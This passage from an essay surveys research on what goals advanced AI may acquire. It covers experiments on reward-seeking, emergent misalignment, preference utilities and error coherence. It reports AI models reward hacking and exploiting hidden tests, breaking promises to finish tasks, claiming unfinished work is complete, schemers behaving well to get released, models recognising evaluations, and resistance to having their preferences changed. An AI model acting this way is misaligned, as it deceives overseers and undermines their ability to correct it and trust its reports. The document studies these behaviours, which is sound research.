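The third step matters most for the AI's final goals. Agent-3 might loosen its concept of honesty so that a convenient exaggeration no longer counts as a lie, or decide that being helpful matters more than being honest. It might also turn an instrumental goal into a final one. For example, it might at first gather information because it has worked out that this will help the user. Repeating that reasoning every time takes effort, so training may gradually remove it and leave a desire for information for its own sake.

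For example, suppose gathering information helps in all but 10 of 1,000 training tasks, and wastes 1 point in each of those 10. An AI that always checks beforehand whether gathering information will help avoids this waste but loses 0.02 points per task, or 20 points in total. An AI that simply likes information loses only 10 points, so training favours it. If gathering information were a waste in 100 tasks, the second AI would lose 100 points and training would favour the one that checks. Goals that help with nearly every task are therefore the most likely to become final, and these are the instrumentally convergent goals.

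This would change which world states the AI ranks highest. Unlike the pi-calculator, an AI that had come to want power stations for their own sake would keep its last one instead of using it up.

The same process could instead produce an AI that wants reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, considers a schemer that seeks high scores only to protect some other goal. If it can never act on that goal during training, the goal may fade from disuse, leaving an AI that seeks reward for its own sake. Both accounts assume that training removes unneeded reasoning, but they differ about which instrumental goal the AI is left with.

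### Measuring reward-seeking

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, have since studied reward-seeking directly. They point out that an AI trying to please its grader acts like one trying to do what its developers want whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. They told the two apart by changing what models believed about the grader.

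For each belief, they generated about 4,600 fake articles, memos and other documents. They trained one copy of a model on documents saying that OpenAI's automatic grader prefers one style of code and OpenAI's leaders prefer another, and a second copy on documents that reversed the preferences. If the model follows the grader, the two copies will write code in different styles. The documents had to mention both preferences because a model that learned only what the grader likes might infer that users like it too.

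Højmark and colleagues could have put the grader's preference in the prompt, but models sometimes identify this as a test. One model chose what users wanted because it predicted that graders would reward that. This weakens the objection that testers could easily catch a reward-seeker with a test designed to expose one.

They tested the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leaders respectively. It mostly identified whom each model was trained to please, though the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They then applied the method to four stages of a reinforcement learning run, without safety training, for OpenAI's o3 model. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the preference for the grader grew during the run, while preferences between the other parties changed much less.

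In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing tasks and OpenAI's leaders want honesty, or the reverse. These are the rates at which the model broke its promise:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
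| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the model's belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early stage and by about 68 at the late stage. The 87 per cent figure is close to the late model's rate before it saw any of the documents. The large difference therefore comes mainly from the documents that said the grader rewards honesty, which made the model break promises much less often.

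Reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating the test, strengthened the tendency. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points in OpenAI's original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version that others had trained to reward-hack. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

Larsen's 5 per cent now looks low, at least for systems trained like this o3 run. Suppose the findings are four times as likely if reinforcement will feature prominently in Agent-3's goals as if it won't. Kokotajlo's 50 per cent should then rise to 80, Lifland's 20 to 50, and Larsen's 5 to about 17. (The factor of four is only an illustration, and the three could reasonably disagree about it.)

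The experiments don't show that any model wants reward as a final goal. Højmark and colleagues say that their definition also covers a model that pleases graders to protect some other goal. The behavioral selection essay describes a test that could distinguish some of these cases. Developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A model that wants reward as a final goal will accept, even if it knows that the developers will then retrain it. A model that wants to keep its influence after training will refuse, to avoid giving itself away.

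Cheating in other evaluations is hard to interpret for the same reason. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, another organisation that tests AI systems, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. A model could do this because scoring highly is its final goal or because a high score would help it achieve something else.

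### Personas and emergent misalignment

The second step of Kokotajlo's story treats the assistant as a persona, a character that the model has learned to play consistently. If that is right, training on one kind of bad behaviour might bring out a character that is bad in other ways too. Betley and colleagues found something like this in early 2025. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that they trained several well-behaved language models on answers containing insecure code. The models went on to write insecure code, and also became toxic in conversations unrelated to code. This effect, called emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

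Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. The code in the educational examples was still insecure, so insecure code alone doesn't explain the effect. An assistant that supplies flawed code for a lesson can be kind, while one that gives it to an unsuspecting user is careless or malicious, and the models seem to have learned which kind of assistant they were. The new training may also have weakened the earlier safety training, but that by itself doesn't explain why the educational framing made a difference.

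Reward hacking can have a similar effect. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* calls misaligned personas the main problem of this kind that developers have faced in practice, and reports that models that learned to reward-hack in real production training environments became severely misaligned more generally. This supports the "other" hypothesis, because the additional bad behaviour seems to come from characters the model already knew how to play. It also shows that the hypotheses can combine, since reinforcement for cheating brought out a persona that nobody had rewarded.

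If a model's personas come from its training text, changing that text might improve them. Kokotajlo cites a preliminary Anthropic experiment in which text about AIs' tendency to reward-hack seemed to make a model more likely to do so. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether training on reassuring documents could stop reward hacking from making a model worse in other ways, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 generated documents mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. The documents portrayed reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and repair faults in their tests. This training did not protect the model from emergent misalignment when it learned to reward-hack.

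So a model trained on text saying that cheating is harmless can apparently still become worse by cheating. Telling a model during training that it is allowed to cheat can work better, though Højmark and colleagues call this only a partial remedy. A forecaster therefore can't predict an AI's future character directly from the stories in its training text. However, this result comes from one model and one set of documents, and text might have more influence if it appeared throughout a model's original training.

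### Goals that depend on the situation

All three forecasters gave an if-else compromise a probability of at least 80 per cent, and later evidence fits that prediction well. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Anthropic researchers found that one of their experimental models cared about reward hacking when writing code but behaved well in conversation. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, rarely schemes, but it has done so to protect animal welfare in some situations and to avoid long-term harm in others. It may have cared about both all along but had reason to act on only one in each situation.

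Current models also have motives that don't fit neatly under reinforcement or proxies. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) describes its author's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on difficult tasks. The models often skipped the harder parts of a task and then claimed to have finished. When asked directly whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they hadn't. The author calls this behavior "apparent-success-seeking" and attributes much of it to a jumble of habits that score well in training rather than a single coherent goal.

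This is one person's experience, mostly with tasks near the limit of what the models could do, and the author gives a 70 per cent chance that the problem will be much smaller within a year. Still, the quick admissions are evidence against a carefully hidden plan. They fit if-else goals better, because the same model oversells its work in a report and corrects its claims when asked.

A jumble of habits may not last through training. The behavioral selection essay argues that an AI with a separate motive for every situation does badly in new situations, so training on varied tasks will favour more general motives, such as a desire for reward. However, if developers use only a few scoring methods, an AI could do well with a separate motive for each method.

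### Deciding which hypothesis was right

If Agent-3 existed and sought apparent success, as the Opus models seemed to, a judge could classify its goal as reinforcement, a proxy, or an unintended version of being helpful. The forecast has no rule for choosing among these descriptions or for deciding when a goal is prominent enough to count.

The choice would determine which forecaster had done best, even though the behaviour being judged was the same. A common way to score a probability is to square its difference from the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower scores are better. If the judge decides that reinforcement featured prominently, Kokotajlo scores 0.25, Lifland 0.64 and Larsen 0.90. If the judge decides that it didn't, Kokotajlo still scores 0.25, but Lifland scores 0.04 and Larsen 0.0025. Forecasts of particular experiments would avoid this problem. For example, each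 forecaster could have predicted how often a late version of o3 would break its promise in each condition.

The forecast also largely leaves out the possibility that developers will notice a bad goal and try to remove it. One reader argued that developers would correct reward hacking more readily than a desire for resources, because reward hacking is easier to see and costs them money. The o3 run included no safety training, so it may overstate how much reward-seeking would remain in a finished product. But *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that tests which catch an AI openly seeking reward might let through a schemer that behaves well in order to be released.

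The same essay explains better than Kokotajlo's list why the question is difficult. It sorts the motives that would score best in training into three groups: wanting reward or something close to it, scheming, and a mix of motives that together score well. All three can score equally well, so a forecaster has to choose between them on other grounds, and those grounds conflict. There are more possible schemers, but an AI that wants reward directly needs less reasoning to get it, and specialised habits may need less still. If the scoring is flawed, the goals developers intended are at a disadvantage, though they may survive because training can't reward a cheat that the AI never tries.

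*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* is the latest update to the AI 2027 team's forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. A change in the expected date would not by itself change the probabilities for Agent-3's goals.

Even a correct forecast about Agent-3 would not establish what a superintelligence would want. In AI 2027, Agent-3 ends up with a distorted version of the Spec, while its more capable successor, Agent-4, ends up with proxies and instrumental goals. Kokotajlo also expects that an AI's goals may be stable only in familiar situations. He compares this to two friends with the same values who take a philosophy class and find that they disagree strongly about utopias and runaway trolleys. Their earlier behaviour had not revealed the disagreement, and either friend might have answered differently after watching a different film the night before.

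Reflection could change an AI's goals without any further training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by the same author, names reflection as the most important thing the model leaves out. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* describes how it might begin. Developers train an assistant to work out what a user's request means and to clear up anything uncertain. The assistant could apply the same skill to itself, ask whether following requests is its top-level goal, and find that it isn't sure.

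## Measuring the preferences of present models and extrapolating

Kokotajlo's forecast concerns an imaginary system, but researchers can ask existing language models which world states they prefer. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) did this on a large scale and found that a model's choices largely fit a single ranking, and that the fit improves as models become more capable. If this trend continued, measurements on present models might reveal something about a superintelligence's ranking. Later studies have questioned what the choices mean and whether models act on them.

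### From choices to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some were about the model itself, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, and others were about the world, such as a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They showed a model two outcomes labelled A and B, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer with one letter. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options because a model doesn't always give the same answer.

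To turn the answers into utilities, they used a random-utility model. It treats the utility of an outcome x as a fresh draw from a bell curve each time the outcome comes up, with average μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The language model then picks whichever outcome has the higher draw. The probability that it picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. A computer searches for the averages and variances that best match all the answers.

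This small example uses three outcomes from earlier sections and invented answers. Suppose a model chooses 20 times between the outcomes in each pair, and every variance is 1/2, so the square root of the sum of two variances is 1. The first outcome's average utility minus the second's is then the z for which Φ(z) equals the share of times the model chose the first.

| Comparison | Times the model picks the first | Difference in utility |
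|---|---|---|
| Shared or Quiet | 14 of 20 | 0.52 |
| Quiet or Computers | 17 of 20 | 1.04 |

Setting the utility of Computers to 0 gives Quiet a utility of 1.04 and Shared 1.56. The table doesn't compare Shared with Computers, but these utilities imply that the model should pick Shared about 19 times in 20, since Φ(1.56) is about 0.94. If it does, one set of utilities explains all three comparisons. If it instead picks Computers 12 times in 20, its preferences form a cycle and no utilities will fit them well.

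The differences in utility are estimated from how often the model picks each outcome. If it picked Shared over Quiet all 20 times, the answers would show that Shared ranks higher, but not by how much. Mazeika and colleagues therefore chose many of their later questions from pairs that seemed close in utility.

### How coherence changed with capability

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models and compared their coherence with their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. More capable models had stronger preferences, gave more consistent answers when the options were swapped, and produced fewer cycles. A model that chose at random between each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns of choices are cycles. For the largest models, the rate was below 1 per cent. The utilities fitted to more capable models were also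 better at predicting choices left out of the fitting.

A high score shows that the choices fit one order, but that order may have nothing to do with values. A program that always picked the longer description would get a perfect score. Translating the descriptions would change that program's ranking, since their relative lengths differ between languages. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into seven languages, and GPT-4o's utilities remained strongly correlated. The utilities also stayed similar after changes to the spelling, labels and phrasing of the questions, and when long passages of unrelated software code came before them. So GPT-4o was apparently responding to the meaning of the outcomes.

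The researchers then checked whether the utilities predicted choices about gambles. In the example above, a gamble with an even chance of Shared or Computers has an expected utility of 0.78, and Quiet has a utility of 1.04, so the model should usually prefer Quiet. The gap between a gamble's fitted utility and its expected utility shrank as models became more capable. The same was true when the models had to judge the probabilities themselves, such as the chance that a candidate would win an election.

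In another test, the models answered freely instead of choosing a letter. One question asked which painting from a certain museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities help predict answers outside the original format, though the choices were hypothetical.

### Exchange rates between lives

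The best-known results concern how GPT-4o trades lives in one country against lives in another. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for the utility of saving N lives in each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b.

Here b is the utility of saving one life, and a determines how much the utility grows with the number of lives. The exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that has the same utility as one life in another. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist's. It also placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that the model may deny such preferences if asked directly.

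The curve makes the exchange rate very sensitive to how strongly a model's answers depend on the number of lives. Suppose a is 0.5 for both countries, and b is 1.15 higher for Japan. One Japanese life then has the same utility as e^(1.15/0.5), or about ten, American lives. If a were 0.25 and nothing else changed, the rate would be about 100 to one. A model whose answers depend mildly on the country and hardly at all on the number of lives can therefore seem to value lives in different countries extremely unequally.

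*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested how far this finding depends on making the model choose, by having GPT-4o compare lives in 11 countries on two scales. On the four-point scale, which had no neutral answer, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, much as it had for Mazeika and colleagues. On the five-point scale, which let it answer that it had no preference, it did so for every pair of countries.

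GPT-4o may value the lives equally and use the country's name only to break ties. But a tie-breaker should stop mattering once one option saves more people, and an exchange rate of ten to one implies that the preference often outweighs a difference in numbers. Alternatively, the model may have learned in training that "no preference" is the proper answer to such questions, whatever it would do in a real emergency. A test that offered unequal numbers of lives and a neutral answer would help distinguish these explanations.

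### Option order and neutral answers

When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two outcomes, it tended to pick the one labeled A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the format requires a choice. Averaging over both orders of the outcomes turns "always A" into an even split, and utilities fitted to these averages predict other choices much better.

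The same habit can produce very different results under another method. If a model always picks A and each pair appears only once, in a random order, its choices between outcomes are random, and a quarter of sets of three outcomes will form cycles. If each pair appears in both orders, its answers average to an even split, and the model seems consistently indifferent. An even split is also compatible with a preferential gap, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album.

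Allowing neutral answers also affects how well models' general statements match their choices in particular cases. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked models about values in the abstract, then gave them specific situations involving those values. Allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions made the two rankings of values agree much better, apparently because it removed weak preferences from the comparison. When models could give neutral answers in the specific situations, many kept answering that it depended or that they had no preference, and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

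GPT-4o's ranking therefore seems to hold when researchers reword the outcomes, but not when they change which answers they allow. Small changes of context can matter too. *Randomness, Not Representation* asked models to judge cover letters as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The role changed some of the cultural preferences in their ratings, though it gave the models no obvious reason to judge the letters differently.

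### Making models do what they choose

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applied the distinction to language models by comparing the principles they endorse with their decisions in detailed scenarios. For example, a model might first say whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save five, then decide what to do about a runaway trolley. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that scenarios like this are also hypothetical, so the model faces no consequences in either case.

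Wang and colleagues instead had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the one they chose. In one experiment, the models could do a certain number of items or twice as many. They chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words or writing Roman numerals, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues. The difference was larger in more capable models. A simple preference for shorter answers can't explain the difference, because the researchers compared tasks with similar lengths of output.

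In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Wang and colleagues had first let the models write about anything they liked, then created questions that would lead to similar writing. Nearly every model preferred these questions to ones that people had asked on Quora. Given two otherwise similar questions, a model would also avoid the one whose honest answer was unwelcome about 86 per cent of the time.

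Wang and colleagues think training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences, since companies want models that will do tedious work. But models also learn from human writing, which contains many complaints about tedious work. The researchers couldn't test models before their later training, so they can't say when the preferences arose. They also found that models prefer well-written questions, which may partly explain why the specially created questions did so well.

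According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic has reported revealed preferences in its system cards (documents in which a developer describes a model and its tests) for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos. The cards cover only Claude models and five features of tasks: helpfulness, harmlessness, difficulty, urgency and how much agency the task involves.

More capable models also had fewer cycles when choosing questions. The correlation between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate was −0.67, so capability accounts for about 45 per cent of the variation between models. Leaving out models that strongly favoured one position weakened the correlation to −0.60. For work tasks from 44 occupations, the correlation without those models was −0.25, which could easily be due to chance with 13 models. These results partly confirm the trend in *Utility Engineering*, but some of the correlation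 reflects weak models that keep choosing the same position. Wang and colleagues also mention *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), in which models' revealed preferences were only moderately coherent.

### Whether preferred outcomes motivate better work

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether a model works harder for an outcome it prefers. They fitted utilities for seven models using the method from *Utility Engineering*. The utilities predicted about 94 per cent of the choices set aside for checking, so these models had coherent rankings too.

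They then gave the models writing tasks, including essays, translations and summaries of grant proposals, and presented them as competitions. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that ranked high for that model in one version of the task and low in the other. Other AI models judged which piece of writing was better, without knowing which outcome the sponsor had promised. The percentages exclude ties.

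| What Zhou and Ackerman compared | How often the first piece won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have written better, because asking them to make an effort improved their essays. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't improve their writing. Letting them reason before writing made no difference either.

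Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes shouldn't count as evidence that a model has desires that drive its behaviour elsewhere. This is a serious problem for predicting actions from fitted utilities, but the experiment tests only one way a preference could matter. A good translator may care who wins an election and still translate equally well for either side. Developers train assistants to do good work whatever it is for, and an assistant that had learned this would produce much the same result whether or not it had preferences about the outcomes. The result for harmful outcomes shows that the consequences of a task sometimes affect how models do it.

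Wang's models chose which task to do, while Zhou and Ackerman's chose how well to do a task they already had. A model's preferences could affect the first decision but not the second. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study with a similar pattern, where models' preferences matched their advice about donations and some of their refusals but had mixed or no effects on performance.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found another mismatch when it used preferences fitted to models' answers to predict their moves in the final round of several games. It used the final round because a player then has no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models got for themselves, which a forecaster would especially like to know. For the partner's payoff and the effect on the environment, the error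 depended on the game and the model.

### The Hot Mess study

All these studies look for stable patterns in what models choose. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models fail in consistent ways. A model that keeps making the same mistake might be pursuing the wrong goal, but it is harder to describe a model as pursuing any goal if it fails differently each time.

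They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is their term for the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A system that always answers 14 has a squared bias of 16 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. A system that answers 6 half the time and 14 half the time averages 10, so it has no bias and a variance of 16. Its total error is the same, but its error-incoherence is 1.

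A system can become more incoherent by this measure even as its total error falls. Suppose its squared bias falls from 9 to 1 while its variance stays at 1. Its total error falls from 10 to 2, but its error-incoherence rises from 10 to 50 per cent, because most of the consistent error is gone and the random error remains.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included difficult science questions, general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

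In every setting the researchers measured, longer reasoning went with more incoherent errors. This could be because hard questions both need more thought and produce more random errors, so the researchers also compared answers to the same science question. Answers with more reasoning than usual for that question were about as accurate as those with less, but clearly more incoherent. Software repairs that took more steps showed the same pattern.

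Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy general-knowledge questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed about the same or rose, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks came closer to the right point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. They seemed to learn the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

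The paper also reports a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less coherent. This is weak evidence about the agents themselves, because observers may find clever behaviour incoherent when they can't follow it, as someone who doesn't know chess might with Deep Blue's moves.

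Hägele and colleagues expect that when advanced AIs fail at complex tasks, the results will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. The tasks they studied had clear right answers and, they believe, rewards that matched those answers. They make an exception for cases where developers reward the wrong thing. A more capable system may then get better at pursuing it, in which case the remaining error will be mostly consistent.

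### Whether the two studies conflict

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al.) found that more capable models are more coherent, while *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele et al.) found that they are often less so. These findings are compatible because the papers define coherence differently. The first measured whether a model's preferences between outcomes were consistent with each other, and the second measured how much of a model's error on a task was random. A chess player who always prefers winning to drawing and drawing to losing, but loses each game through a different blunder, would be coherent by the first measure and incoherent by the second.

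The two methods also treat randomness differently. Mazeika and colleagues averaged many short answers to find the preference behind them, which removes much of the variation that Hägele and colleagues wanted to measure. A consistent error doesn't have to come from a goal. A model may repeatedly give the same wrong answer to a physics question because it has misunderstood the physics.

If a more powerful system had a stable ranking and was good at acting on it, someone who knew the ranking could predict much of what the system would do. But if random errors accumulated over a long task, even perfect knowledge of the ranking would predict the result poorly.

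Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduces the random part of the error. The variance is divided by the number of answers, while the bias stays the same. Suppose a system has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 16, so that 94 per cent of its error is random. Averaging 64 independent answers reduces the variance to 0.25, and bias then causes 80 per cent of the remaining error. The researchers point out that an agent often can't undo an action and try again. But a superintelligence could compare many plans before carrying one out, so randomness in present models is not a strong reason to expect the same of a superintelligence.

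### What the trends would predict

We can't predict what a superintelligence would rank highest from the trend towards coherence alone, since the steward and the pi-calculator are equally coherent. We also need to use trends in what models prefer.

Mazeika and colleagues found several trends as models became more capable. Their utilities became more similar, and they became more opposed to having their own preferences changed. They also became more averse to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, although their attraction to other kinds of power did not change. If all these trends continued, superintelligences would all rank world states in much the same way, dislike taking power by force, and not want people to correct them.

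For the trends to continue that far, training methods would have to stay similar, and models would have to behave the same way whether or not they were being tested. The preferences would also have to hold in situations unlike those in the tests, and after the models reflected on them.

### Changes in training

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that models' preferences converge because developers train them on much of the same text. A superintelligence trained mostly on something else might not share those preferences. Later training can also change a model's preferences quickly. The researchers simulated a citizens' assembly by having a model play members of the American public, then trained a small Llama model on the assembly's answers to about 10,000 questions. The Llama model's agreement with the assembly on questions outside its training rose from 73 to 91 per cent.

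This helps developers who want to choose a model's preferences, but it makes extrapolation less reliable. If one round of training can move a model's choices that far, a forecaster can infer little about a later model from a trend across models unless they know how developers will train it. Preferences also shifted during the o3 run discussed in the previous section, where the model's preference for its grader grew between stages.

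### Situations outside the tests

Choosing between two sentences is very different from having the power to bring about what they describe. Some results already change when models can act as well as write. When Wang and colleagues asked models to write whatever they liked, 84 per cent of the essays were contemplative, and many were about memory or attention. With internet access and other tools, the models behaved less alike. Some drew mathematical patterns, and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

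Measuring more kinds of preference can help. *Randomness, Not Representation* grouped countries by six aspects of culture, then tried to recover the groups from only some of those aspects. For both human data and models' answers, the results were little better than chance with one or two aspects but good with most of them. The researchers could check these results against the full set of six, but nobody can list all the kinds of situation that a superintelligence would create and check whether today's tests cover enough of them.

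### Reflection

Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare futures in which one of the model's preferences had been reversed with other outcomes. Larger models tended to rank a future lower the stronger the preference they would lose. This opposition to changed preferences, which grows with model size, fits Omohundro's argument that agents will protect their goals. Mazeika and colleagues say the result doesn't show that present models actively resist changes. An agent that dislikes changes to its preferences may also still undergo them, like the agent that had to decide whether simulated people count as people.

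*The Hot Mess of AI* gives a reason to doubt that reflection would lead a model to one predictable conclusion. On open-ended safety questions, answers varied more where the models reasoned for longer. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time it was asked the same question about being disconnected. The questions that led to longer reasoning may have been harder, and a far more capable system might answer them more consistently. But if the same model can reason to several different answers, its ranking before reflection may be a poor guide to its ranking afterwards.

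### Behaviour under test

Wang and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 which found that recent models often recognise evaluations. This can badly distort a measurement. Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of tests and always chooses the kind option in those, but chooses it only half the time otherwise. The tester will see kind choices in 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95 per cent of tests, although the rate outside tests is only 50 per cent.

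Wang and colleagues think their results are fairly safe from this problem because the models had to do the tasks they chose, and it isn't obvious which choice a tester would want. That seems right for a choice between sorting 20 words and sorting 40, but it is less convincing for questions about an AI taking power by force, where any capable model can tell which answer people would approve of.

The trend against coercive power is therefore hard to interpret. More capable models might care more about not coercing people, or they might be better at recognising the answer that testers want. To find out which, researchers would need to give a model choices it believes are real, or read its preferences from its internal workings. Mazeika and colleagues took a step towards the second by training simple programs to predict a model's utilities from its internal activity. The predictions were better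 for larger models. But the programs were trained on the model's stated choices, so they could have learned to predict the answers a model gives rather than what it would do with power.

### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

Researchers can test extrapolation on a small scale by checking whether weaker models' preferences predict those of stronger ones. Wang's 20 models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 12 on a capability index, to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 57. Two models' rankings of question types typically had a correlation of about 0.79, where 1 would mean the same order. For types of work, the correlation was only 0.5 to 0.6, and some pairs of models had almost unrelated rankings.

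On the work tasks, weak models tended to agree with each other, as did strong models. Predictions of the strong models' preferences based only on the weak models would therefore have been less accurate than the average correlation suggests. Wang and colleagues suggest that training may differ between the two groups, or that some preferences appear only as models become more capable. Either would make a superintelligence's preferences harder to forecast, because the gap in capability is much larger and the change in training is probably larger too.
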